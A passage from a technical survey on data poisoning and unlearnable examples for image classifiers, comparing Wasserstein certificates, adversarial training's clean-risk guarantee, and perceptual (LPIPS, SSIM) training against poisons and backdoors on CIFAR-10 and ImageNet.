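Noise in the flows does less damage than noise in the pixels because light that moves between two pixels inside a patch leaves the patch's total brightness unchanged. Only flows across the patch's edge change that total. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132, at 98% accuracy, compared with 0.0062 for ordinary pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.00022, at 77.6% accuracy, which is too small to cover moving the light of one average pixel by one place.

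In tests, the smoothed MNIST classifier withstood changes about a hundred times larger than its certificate covered. But Levine and Feizi used the attack by Wong and colleagues, so much of that gap may reflect the attack's weakness. Even against this attack, smoothing did worse than adversarial training when the changes were large. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) also reports limited success with smoothing, on data recorded over time instead of images.

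*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) applies existing proof methods to the flows directly, without noise. For a three-layer MNIST network, it certifies radii about four times as large as those from smoothing, but the method gets much worse as networks get deeper.

Another family of proofs tracks an interval of possible values for every pixel and passes these intervals through the network. This approach fails entirely for Wasserstein limits because, as Wong and colleagues point out, a small Wasserstein ball lets an attacker empty any single pixel into its neighbours, or fill it from them, which makes every interval as wide as it can be. The certificates for poisoned training by Sosnin and colleagues also rely on intervals, so they would probably guarantee very little against Wasserstein changes to training images.

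### Why this matters little for poisoning so far

No published poisoning attack or unlearnable-example method appears to limit each training picture by its Wasserstein distance from the original, though several come close in name or technique. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) studies people who sell training data at prices that depend on how much a model memorises each example. One of its attacks changes pictures to make the Wasserstein distance as large as possible. Altering ten CIFAR-10 pictures this way raised one of three memorisation scores and slightly lowered the other two, while a simpler attack based on matrix inversion raised all three.

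Other work uses the Wasserstein distance to compare things other than two images. In InkDrop, Yang and colleagues use it to compare a network's predicted labels. The Wasserstein Backdoor, described in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), uses a version of it to make the activations from triggered pictures resemble those from clean ones. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) applies it to whole datasets of unlearnable examples but limits the change to each picture in l2. *WaNet* (2021) plants a backdoor by warping pictures slightly, which moves pixels, but it limits the warp rather than the Wasserstein distance. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) still uses an l-infinity limit, which is more typical.

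The time projection takes is an obstacle, though probably not the whole explanation. At the speed that Wong and colleagues report, projecting all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures once would take five to seven minutes. A poisoning attack with 50 steps, the number they used in adversarial training, would need four to six hours for projection alone. The method by Wu and colleagues would cut this to roughly half an hour, which is manageable for any research group. But ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures with 49 times as many values each, so the Sinkhorn version of the same attack would take seven to ten months on one graphics card.

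A defender who uses adversarial training has to repeat this computation on every pass through the data. At the Sinkhorn speed, the 200 passes that Hu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 would take five to seven weeks, though stopping each search at the first successful change would shorten that time.

The defence could work in principle, because the basic argument for adversarial training requires only that the distance be symmetric, and the Wasserstein distance is symmetric when the cost of moving mass is straight-line distance and both images have the same total mass. But the weak first attack shows how easily a defender could train against only a small part of the Wasserstein ball.

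A Wasserstein limit would also allow poisons that already work, such as the single-pixel changes in One-Pixel Shortcut. Moving all the light out of one pixel of average brightness in a CIFAR-10 picture gives a Wasserstein distance of about 0.001, so even the small radius of 0.005 would let an attacker black out about five pixels in every picture of a class.

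## Wasserstein distance between datasets and the guarantee for adversarial training

Tao and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance between whole datasets to prove that adversarial training defends against availability poisoning. This distance is computed by moving examples instead of light, and the length of each move is how much the picture has to change. The result holds even if the attacker has changed every training picture.

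### Moving examples between datasets

An example z is a picture x with its label y. The cost of turning z into another example z′ is

c(z, z′) = Δ(x, x′) if y = y′, and ∞ if y ≠ y′

where Δ is some distance between two pictures. A transport plan γ now pairs the examples of a clean distribution D with those of a poisoned distribution D̂. For any p of at least 1,

Wₚ(D, D̂) = ( min over γ of E[ c(z, z′)ᵖ ] )^(1/p)

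W1 is the average movement under the cheapest plan. As p grows, the largest movements dominate the average, and in the limit only the largest one counts:

W∞(D, D̂) = min over γ of the largest c(z, z′) in the plan

Suppose a dataset has two cat pictures with average brightness 10 and 20, and a dog picture with average brightness 50, and we describe each picture only by that number. Brightening all three by 2 gives a W1 of 2 and a W∞ of 2. Brightening only the first cat picture by 6 also gives a W1 of 2, since (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, but a W∞ of 6. A W1 limit of 2 therefore allows both attacks, while a W∞ limit of 2 allows only the first.

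If the attacker moves the first cat to 20 and the second to 10, each picture changes by 10, but both distances are 0 because the dataset still contains the same examples. The change would not affect a learner that shuffles the data. If the attacker instead relabels one cat as a dog, both distances are infinite, because every plan has to turn some cat into a dog.

In a large dataset, the W1 and W∞ limits are very different. With 50,000 pictures, a W1 budget of 2 lets the attacker move 500 of them by 200 each, which may be enough to make their labels false. A W∞ budget of ε limits the change to every picture, as research on availability poisoning usually does. If an attacker changes each picture by at most ε and keeps its label, the poisoned dataset is within W∞ distance ε of the clean one, because pairing each picture with its altered version is a valid transport plan.

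Δ can be chosen freely, for example as l2 distance, l-infinity distance, LPIPS, or even the image-level Wasserstein distance. A W∞ limit therefore builds on norm or perceptual distances rather than replacing them. With l-infinity as Δ, a W∞ limit of 8/255 allows practically the same attacks as the usual l-infinity ball around each image, but makes it easier to reason about the whole dataset at once.

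### The theorem and its proof

Write R(f, D) for the average loss of a classifier f on D. Write R_ε(f, D) for its adversarial risk, which is the average loss after every picture has moved to the worst point within distance ε. The theorem by Tao and colleagues is that if W∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε, then for every classifier f

R(f, D) ≤ R_ε(f, D̂)

The proof uses a plan that pairs each clean example (x, y) with a poisoned example (x̂, y) that has the same label and lies within ε of it. Such a plan exists because W∞ is at most ε. Since Δ is symmetric, x is also within ε of x̂, so the loss of f on x cannot exceed its worst loss within ε of x̂. Averaging over all the pairs gives R(f, D) ≤ R_ε(f, D̂).

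The defender cares about the left side but cannot measure it without clean data. The right side involves only the poisoned data and is the quantity adversarial training is designed to minimise.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports an experiment consistent with this account. Networks trained on altered images learned them almost perfectly, but did as badly on the original versions as on clean test data. For such a network, the clean training images are adversarial examples. They lie close to the altered images it was trained on, and adversarial training searches that neighborhood for inputs the network misclassifies.

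The proof does not ensure that the right side is small, though, so the bound can be true but useless. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 pictures with an l-infinity radius of 8/255. It classified 82.2% of clean test pictures correctly, and 47.0% under the strongest set of attacks at that radius. So even without poisoning, the theorem can guarantee at most 47% accuracy for a network that reaches 82%.

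An attacker can also make the right side larger with well-chosen poison. If Δ satisfies the triangle inequality, this increase is limited, because everything within ε of a poisoned picture is within 2ε of the clean one. A learner who truly minimises adversarial risk on the poisoned data will therefore have a clean risk no higher than the lowest adversarial risk, at radius 2ε, that any available classifier achieves on the clean data. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, this limit is low only if some available classifier is robust at 16/255, which is even harder to achieve than robustness at 8/255.

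If the defender's radius ε is smaller than the attacker's budget, the clean picture may lie outside the region the defender searches, and the bound no longer holds. If ε is larger than the budget, the bound holds but is looser.

Projected gradient descent only approximates the worst case, so the loss a defender measures can be lower than the true adversarial risk. Tao and colleagues suggest using certified training methods instead of projected gradient descent. They also note that the theorem treats the data as an unordered distribution, so it does not cover an attacker who exploits the order in which a learner sees the examples.

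### An example with thousands of weak features

Tao and colleagues illustrate the attack and the defence with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has mean y, and each of d weak features has mean ηy. The features vary independently around their means with standard deviation σ.

Let σ be 1 and η be 0.01. A single weak feature then predicts the label correctly 50.4% of the time, barely better than chance, while the strong feature alone does so 84% of the time. But 10,000 weak features together predict the label as accurately as the strong one, and the best classifier for clean data uses them all.

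The attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.02, which is one fiftieth of its random variation. The first poison moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.01y to −0.01y, so the weak features point to the opposite label. Ordinary training then gives them negative weights, which are wrong for clean data. The second poison moves the means the other way, to 0.03y, so ordinary training gives the weak features too much weight.

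With Φ as the normal distribution function, the accuracies on clean data are:

- after training on clean data, Φ( √(1 + dη²) / σ )
- after the first poison, Φ( (1 − dη²) / (σ√(1 + dη²)) )
- after the second poison, Φ( (1 + 3dη²) / (σ√(1 + 9dη²)) )
- using the strong feature alone, Φ( 1/σ )

| Weak features | Clean data | First poison | Second poison | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92% | 50% | 90% | 84% |
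| 40,000 | 99% | 9% | 98% | 84% |

With 40,000 weak features, the first poison makes the classifier wrong far more often than guessing would.

Suppose the learner trains adversarially, with an l-infinity radius of 0.02, on data containing the first poison. Adversarial perturbations can move a weak feature's mean from −0.01y back to 0.01y, or further away to −0.03y. Any weight on that feature, positive or negative, then increases the adversarial risk. The best linear classifier therefore gives zero weight to all the weak features and gets 84% accuracy.

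The theorem's bound is nearly exact here. This classifier's adversarial accuracy on the poisoned data is 83.6%, so the theorem guarantees at least that accuracy on clean data, and the actual figure is 84.1%. That is still 8 points lower than with training on clean data, and the gap is nearly 15 points when there are 40,000 weak features, because adversarial training discards every feature the attacker could have reversed, including the useful ones.

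Against the second poison, the same training loses almost no accuracy. The worst case lowers each weak mean from 0.03y to 0.01y, its original value, so the learner learns nearly the same weights as on clean data and its accuracy returns to 92%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Real networks can't be solved with formulas, so Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Both the attacker's budget and the training radius were 8/255 in l-infinity. One poison was the learned noise of Feng and colleagues. Four others pushed pictures towards the wrong class or their own class, using either a separate change for each picture or one pattern for the whole class. The last added one random pattern per class.

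| Poison | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Noise of Feng and colleagues | 15.8% | 82.8% |
| Towards a wrong class, per picture | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Towards its own class, per picture | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| Towards a wrong class, per class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| Towards its own class, per class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| Random pattern, per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

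Each number comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the recovery is far too large to be chance. Adding random noise of the same size during training, without searching for the worst case, barely helped against most of the poisons. When the training data are clean, the defence lowers accuracy by nine points.

Random patterns were the fastest attack to make and did about as well as any other. They took six seconds, compared with about five days for the noise of Feng and colleagues. But they didn't work on every network. In a test with an l2 budget, a DenseNet-121 learned from the randomly patterned pictures without much trouble.

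A defender may be able to use a smaller radius than the theorem requires. With an l2 poison budget of 0.5, the best training radius was about 0.1 for random patterns, 0.25 for changes made separately to each picture and 0.4 for the other class-wide patterns.

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, found much the same for error-minimising noise with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Without the usual random crops and flips, accuracy was 10% at a training radius of 2/255, 70% at 4/255 and 77% at 6/255, then fell to 72% at 8/255 and 62% at 16/255. These poisons evidently don't make full use of their budgets. A defender who picks a small radius based on such results is assuming that future attackers will also use their budgets inefficiently.

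Choosing Δ badly can matter more than choosing ε badly. Tao and colleagues show this with a dataset in which each picture has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photo, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Ordinary networks learn only the digits, so their accuracy drops to about 49%, or chance level, when the digits are random.

Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training on these pictures with an l-infinity ball of radius 0.3 and got no more than 52%. Tao and colleagues allowed any change to the digit and none to the photo, and their networks reached 89 to 91% with random digits. This shows that the theorem works with unusual distances, but the method depended on knowing which half of the picture was the distraction, which a defender with scraped photos rarely knows.

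### Protecting a single picture

The theorem limits an average, so it is nearly irrelevant to targeted poisoning. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, misclassifying one changes the error by only 0.01 percentage points. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors, because pictures that contain a trigger are not part of the clean distribution.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts adversarial training to these attacks. At each step, the method randomly splits the batch into images to poison (about three quarters) and stand-in targets. It then runs a short poisoning attack, usually five steps of the gradient matching from *Witches' Brew*, to make the network give the targets a chosen wrong label. The network trains on the whole batch with its original labels, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisoned images.

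In 20 trials per attack on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to zero and that of MetaPoison from 70% to 10%. These attackers had adapted their methods to the defence. A backdoor attack that made small changes to the training pictures still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 56%. With so few trials, the true success rate of gradient matching could still be several percent.

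Ordinary adversarial training also defends against targeted poisons, but it lowers accuracy more than the method of Geiping and colleagues. They compared the two when the learner retrains only a network's last layer and the attacker alters 1% of the pictures by up to 16/255. Ordinary adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, but accuracy fell from 92.0% to 77.8%. Their own method allowed 10% success and kept accuracy at 88.6%. Two filters that remove suspicious pictures did better than either method in this test, with no successful attacks and accuracy above 91%. But Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisoned pictures, and the filters did badly against some other attacks.

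In their tests with visible triggers, the set of permitted changes again decided the result. The attacker pasted a 4-by-4-pixel logo into 5% of the training pictures, and the backdoor worked 80% of the time. Training with small patches of random noise reduced this only to 66%, while using patches cut from other photos reduced it to 26% with hardly any loss of accuracy. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours instead of 17 minutes and didn't help, perhaps because such patches are hard to optimise.

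### Poisons with a larger budget than the defence

Several later attacks remain effective against adversarial training, and some papers present them as evidence of a weakness in it. Whether they conflict with the theorem depends on the two budgets and on what the researchers measured.

The noise in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, which keeps the loss low even during adversarial training, comes from a problem with three levels, where δᵘ is the owner's noise and δᵃ the learner's worst change:

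min over θ of E [ min over ‖δᵘ‖ ≤ ρᵘ of max over ‖δᵃ‖ ≤ ρᵃ of L(θ, x + δᵘ + δᵃ, y) ]

A ResNet-18 reached 48.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training with a radius ρᵃ of 4/255 on data corrupted within a noise budget ρᵘ of 8/255. The same training gave 89.5% accuracy when the training data was clean and 88.6% when it contained the older error-minimising noise.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the attacker's budget is twice the defender's radius. The paper explains that the noise needs the larger budget because, if ρᵃ is at least as large as ρᵘ, the learner can choose δᵃ = −δᵘ, which cancels the noise and restores the clean picture, so the worst-case loss can't fall below the loss on the clean picture. Here the symmetry that proves the theorem limits what the owner's noise can achieve. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) assumes that the noise budget exceeds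 the training radius, since the problem would otherwise not be feasible.

The protection is also less reliable than it appears from the headline figure. A DenseNet-121 trained on the protected data at a radius of 4/255 reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 83.3% when trained on clean data. The noise has to be generated with the learner's random crops and flips in mind, and a version that wasn't gave no protection at that radius.

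Partial protection also depends on the radius. When the owner altered 80% of the pictures, a learner training at radius 2/255 gained nothing from them. At 4/255, the altered pictures raised accuracy from 79.4% to 88.1%, so they were nearly as useful as clean ones.

The poison in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) went further, cutting an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 51.7% to 0.57%. The network's accuracy under attack on the poisoned training data stayed above 90%. Zhu and colleagues give the poison budget as 16/255 and the training radius as 8/255, so the defender was again searching too small a region. The drop was also in accuracy under attack, which the theorem does not bound.

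Zhu and colleagues try to work out how much larger the poison budget has to be. They ask when a single pattern per class can make the data linearly separable, meaning that a simple weighted sum of pixel values is enough to tell the classes apart, even after the learner has moved every picture by up to ε. A network that finds such an easy rule tends to learn it first and ignore the content. They prove that a poison budget of 4ε is enough if

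exp(−dε²/8) + exp(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC)

where d is the number of values in a picture, N the number of pictures and C the number of classes.

The condition is hard to meet for small pictures. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per picture, 50,000 training pictures and ten classes, so ε must be at least 0.19, or about 48/255. The matching poison could change pixels by up to about 190/255, which would ruin the pictures. For ImageNet, with 150,528 values per picture, 1.28 million pictures and 1,000 classes, the condition starts to hold at about 9/255, with a poison of about 35/255. Zhu and colleagues cite as confirmation that adversarial training at 2/255 fails against noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The four-to-one ratio matches, but their theorem doesn't apply at such a small radius.

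Their second, more useful result is that if a poison of some size makes the clean dataset linearly separable, increasing that size by the learner's radius is enough to keep the dataset separable during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they added a random pattern of ±8/255 to each class, and a linear classifier built from the patterns got 49,963 of the 50,000 training pictures right. An attacker whose budget exceeds the training radius by 8/255 can therefore add a simple cue that remains in nearly every picture during adversarial training, which fits the result of Wang, Wang and Wang.

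Neither result proves that a network will depend on the cue. A poison also doesn't need such a cue to work. The noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* works even though a linear classifier fits only 78% of the images containing it.

### Poisons within the defender's budget

The theorem guarantees that clean risk stays below adversarial risk on the poisoned data, but an attacker can stay within the poison budget and make that adversarial risk high. Zhu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as a proof that poisoning fails whenever the training radius is at least as large as the budget.

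Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, did this with what they call entangled features, which make the altered pictures less useful for training of any kind. With both the poison budget and the training radius at 8/255, the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell by 13.3 percentage points. This result is consistent with the theorem, which proves that a network makes no more errors on clean pictures than it makes under worst-case attack on the poisoned ones. Such networks reach 82% accuracy on clean data, and the minimum the theorem guarantees is 47% or lower, so a drop of 13 points still leaves accuracy well above that minimum.

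Which attack was used still matters to a defender, because adversarial training can lower accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues tested entangled features, ordinary training reached 83.1% accuracy and adversarial training only 73.6%. Ordinary training with stronger random cropping, colour changes and conversion to grey reached 90.8%. But those changes did much worse than adversarial training against most other poisons, so a learner who doesn't know the attack has no obviously safe choice. Wen and colleagues also report that a hybrid of their attack and an older one can harm both ordinary and adversarial training.

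The poison in the 2022 paper by Tao and colleagues instead reduces the robustness that adversarial training is meant to provide. It strengthens the features that already point to a picture's correct class, including the weak ones. In the example with 10,000 weak features, suppose the attacker adds 0.02y to the mean of every feature. The worst-case perturbation in adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 subtracts the same amount, so the learner ends up with the classifier that ordinary training would have found on clean data. That classifier is 92% accurate on clean data but 49% accurate when a test-time attacker can shift each feature by 0.02. The classifier that uses only the strong feature would be 84% accurate under the same attack.

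The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, with the budget and the training radius both at 8/255. Accuracy on clean images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, while accuracy under the strongest attacks fell from 47.0% to 35.4%. The older availability poisons tested for comparison left accuracy under those attacks at about 45% or higher. The result is consistent with the theorem, which covers only clean accuracy, and a defender who measured only clean accuracy would probably be satisfied with the poisoned data.

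Doubling the training radius restores the guarantee. Any picture a test-time attacker can make by changing the clean original by at most ε is within 2ε of the poisoned version, again by the triangle inequality. Adversarial risk on the clean data at radius ε is therefore at most the adversarial risk on the poisoned data at radius 2ε.

Smaller increases in the radius can be enough. A radius of 0.03 works in the example with weak features, and on CIFAR-10 the best radius that Tao and colleagues found for standard adversarial training was 14/255. Training with that radius brought accuracy under the strongest attacks back to 48.6%, with 80.0% accuracy on clean images. They chose it by testing several radii and measuring robustness on clean test data, which a defender who has only poisoned images cannot do.

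## Adversarial training inside an SSIM or LPIPS ball

Fawkes alters photos within a DSSIM budget and Glaze alters artworks within an LPIPS budget, so a learner who scrapes such images might want to train on worst-case changes of the same kind. Tao and colleagues proved that a classifier makes no more errors on clean data than it does under worst-case changes to the poisoned data. This guarantee also holds for DSSIM and LPIPS, because the proof requires only that the distance is symmetric and that the training radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget.

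The triangle inequality isn't needed for the proof, but it is needed to show that every picture in the learner's ball is within 2ε of the clean picture. With LPIPS in its usual squared form, this limit rises to 4ε. DSSIM has no equally simple rule.

Choosing a large enough radius is also harder. For norm balls, *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that two kinds of noise designed to survive adversarial training work only when the training radius is less than half the poison budget. A learner can compare two l-infinity budgets directly, but an LPIPS budget depends on the network used to compute the distance. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured the same set of test-time attacks with two networks, the average distance was 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a ResNet-50.

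### Searching an LPIPS ball

Laidlaw and colleagues developed perceptual adversarial training as a defence against test-time attacks. It solves the usual problem with an LPIPS ball in place of the norm ball:

min over θ of E [ max over x̃ with ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x̃, y) ]

Here φ(x) is the list of all rescaled activations that image x produces, so the distance is Laidlaw and colleagues' unsquared, unweighted version of LPIPS. Because there is no formula for projecting onto an LPIPS ball, they built two attacks that approximate the inner maximum.

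The first, perceptual projected gradient descent, alternates steps and projections as the norm version does. In an l-infinity ball, the best small step follows the signs of the gradient. In an LPIPS ball, it depends on how strongly each pixel affects the activations, which a table J of derivatives records. The attack looks for the step δ that raises the loss fastest while ‖Jδ‖₂ stays below a step size η, and the answer is proportional to

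(JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L

For a 224 by 224 colour picture, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, so the attack approximates the answer with five rounds of a standard iterative method. If the altered picture is then outside the ball, the attack moves it back, either by taking a few steps of Newton's method or by repeatedly halving the line between it and the original.

The choice between these two projections makes a surprising difference to measured robustness. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, one perceptually trained network kept 45.2% accuracy when the attack used halving and 28.7% when it used Newton's method. The ball was the same in both cases, so a learner who had tried only halving would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

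The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

(margin of the wrong answer) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε)

Fawkes and Glaze use a penalty of the same form. LPA makes five attempts, starting with λ at 0.01 and multiplying it by ten whenever the image ends up outside the ball. If the image is still outside at the end, LPA projects it back onto the ball.

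Making five attempts per picture is too slow for training, so the training version, Fast-LPA, makes one attempt while raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the projection. It needs about twice as many forward passes as projected gradient descent in a norm ball, and one extra backward pass. Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 took about 12 hours on one graphics card, far less compute than training against image-level Wasserstein changes.

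Because Fast-LPA skips the projection, some training pictures lie outside the stated ball. Laidlaw and colleagues found that training at a radius of 0.5 with a projection gave similar results to training at 0.4 without one, so the effective radius is larger than the stated one. The theorem still holds, since a larger ball still contains the original.

### Accuracy under test-time attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a self-bounded version, which computes the distance from the activations of the classifier being trained, and a fixed version, which uses the activations of a separate, already trained AlexNet. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network classified correctly under test-time attacks. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, the recolouring attack changes each colour in the same way across the picture, and "all" is the percentage of pictures that withstood every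 attack in the set except LPA. For ImageNet-100, the set also includes a JPEG compression attack.

| Data | Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Perceptual, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
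| CIFAR-10 | Perceptual, fixed AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | l-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | l2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | Perceptual, fixed AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

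Models given perceptual training withstood spatial and recolouring attacks they had not seen in training. On CIFAR-10, training directly on all four attacks reached 21.4% in the "all" column, no better than the self-bounded version, and took four times as long. To explain these results, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the attacks. They found that different kinds of change that look about equally large have similar LPIPS distances but very different l2 and l-infinity distances, so a norm ball containing them all would have to be enormous.

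*MultiRobustBench* (2023) groups perceptual training with defences for learners who only partly know which attacks to expect. Someone who trains on scraped pictures usually has only partial knowledge of the attacks too.

The loss of clean accuracy depends mostly on the radius. Ordinary training reaches 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 89.1% on ImageNet-100. The fixed AlexNet version reached 71.6% on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 1.0, twice the 0.5 used for the self-bounded version. At a radius of 0.7, its clean accuracy rose to 80.0%, but the percentage of images that withstood all the attacks fell to 16.7%.

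For poisoning, the LPA column matters most, because the theorem guarantees only as much clean accuracy as a network keeps under the worst change in the ball. At an LPIPS radius of 0.5, measured with AlexNet, the best CIFAR-10 network kept 9.8% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. The l-infinity network kept 49.0% at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, so its guarantee could be useful. If a learner knows that the poison is l-infinity noise of at most 8/255, perceptual training gives a weaker guarantee, since the self-bounded network kept only 30.2% under such changes.

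A smaller LPIPS radius helps only a little. At a radius of 0.25, LPA still succeeded 76.5% of the time against a network trained to resist it. The changes were fairly faint. When people saw the original and altered pictures for one second each, they reported a difference in 14% of pairs at a radius of 0.25 and 27% at 0.5, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. So most of these failures probably come from the networks rather than from pictures that had come to look like another class. A better training method could therefore improve the guarantee.

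### When poisoned data define the distance

Laidlaw and colleagues note that in self-bounded training the LPIPS distance changes as the classifier learns. This did little harm in their work, which used clean data. Even an untrained network gave distances that matched people's judgements better than l2 did. Poisoned data adds a further difficulty that no published work seems to have examined, so the following argument is inferred from how the method works.

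Suppose the poison is a faint pattern shared by all pictures in a class, and the network has just two channels, one that responds to a picture's content and one that responds to the pattern. Early in training, a poisoned picture might produce activations of (10, 1) and its clean original (10, 0). After rescaling to length 1, these are about 0.10 apart. If the network comes to rely on the pattern, the same two pictures might produce (1, 10) and (1, 0), which are 1.34 apart after rescaling. The original was well inside a ball of radius 0.5 around the poisoned picture and is now far outside it, although no pixel has changed.

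The worst-case search would then exclude pictures without the pattern, because removing it counts as a huge change. Changes to the content would count for little, since the network responds little to content. The adversarial loss could therefore be low while the classifier failed on clean pictures. This would not contradict the theorem, which requires the clean original to lie inside the ball measured by the final network. The learner has no originals, so it cannot check whether this condition holds.

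Adversarial training might prevent the network from relying on the corruption pattern. As long as the original image is inside the ball around the corrupted one, the search can remove the pattern, which raises the loss of a network that relies on it. The result may depend on whether the network comes to rely on the pattern before the search learns to remove it, and a larger radius at the start of training might help.

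A fixed network avoids the problem only if its own training data were clean. The AlexNet that Laidlaw and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had been trained on CIFAR-10. A learner who had only a poisoned copy of the dataset and did the same would measure distance with a network trained on poisoned data. An AlexNet trained on an older, trusted dataset would be safer, although its activations might suit the learner's images less well.

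### Changes that each kind of training misses

The evidence suggests that norm training does not cover perceptual changes, so it can't replace perceptual training. In the table above, networks trained against l-infinity or l2 perturbations had at most 0.5% accuracy under LPA at test time. Hameed and György found something similar with SSIM, also at test time.

An optimiser searching an SSIM ball can get stuck because SSIM is not a concave function of the picture. Hameed and György split SSIM into a brightness term and a combined contrast and structure term, which are easier to handle separately, and gave each its own limit and penalty weight. Their attack takes 1,000 gradient steps for each of nine settings of another weight, or 9,000 steps per picture. Laidlaw and colleagues used ten steps per picture in training, so training inside an SSIM ball, which Hameed and György didn't attempt, needs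 a much faster search.

With no minimum SSIM, the attack fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on every picture, though each had been trained by a different method to resist small changes. For the network that had best withstood l-infinity attacks, only 0.65% of the successful pictures had an SSIM below 0.7, the level at which the researchers judged that people can still recognise the class. The attack therefore works on over 99% of pictures at a minimum SSIM of 0.7, and the reported comparisons imply a success rate close to 90% at a minimum of 0.9.

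These limits are looser than those of tools that protect photos. An SSIM of 0.9 is a DSSIM of 0.05, about seven times the budget of Fawkes, and Hameed and György could see changes even at an SSIM of 0.95. Their results show that adversarial training inside a norm ball does not protect against large but acceptable-looking changes, but they don't show whether it would fail within Fawkes's budget.

They also found that raising the l-infinity budget to 20/255 made some attacked pictures of aeroplanes and deer really look like frogs, dogs or birds. A learner who enlarges the norm ball to cover more kinds of poison would have to train on some of these pictures with false labels. Requiring an SSIM of at least 0.7 removed most of the badly damaged pictures.

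Perceptual training can still leave networks vulnerable to perceptual attacks. *R-LPIPS* refits the weights of LPIPS on altered patches to make the measure more robust, then attacks perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks within an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. Under the R-LPIPS version of LPA, accuracy fell from 9.8% to 0.2% for the fixed AlexNet network and from 2.1% to 0% for the self-bounded network. Under the projected gradient version, it fell from 26.6% to 4.3% and from 13.1% to 3.1%, respectively.

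Part of this drop may come from the difference in scale between the two measures. A limit of 0.5 in R-LPIPS is probably much looser than 0.5 in LPIPS, because R-LPIPS, the refitted measure, gives very small values to changes that LPIPS rates as large. The evidence that people cannot see the changes consists of printed examples, so nobody has shown that the two attacks are equally visible.

The same paper reports another experiment that is more relevant to poisoning. A search for l-infinity changes of at most 0.05 (about 13/255) that maximize LPIPS pushed it above 0.5 on nearly every ImageNet-100 test picture. An attacker who knew that the learner trained within an LPIPS radius of 0.5 could therefore look for poison that stays within the usual 16/255 limit but falls outside the LPIPS ball, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

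### Tests on poisoned data

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) appear to have published the only test of perceptual training on poisoned data, in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. They planted four backdoors in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained networks with l2, l-infinity, spatial and self-bounded perceptual changes, the last with LPIPS radii from 0.1 to 0.5. Two of the backdoors used small visible patches as triggers. The other two altered the whole picture, one by blending in a faint Hello Kitty and the other, WaNet, by warping it slightly.

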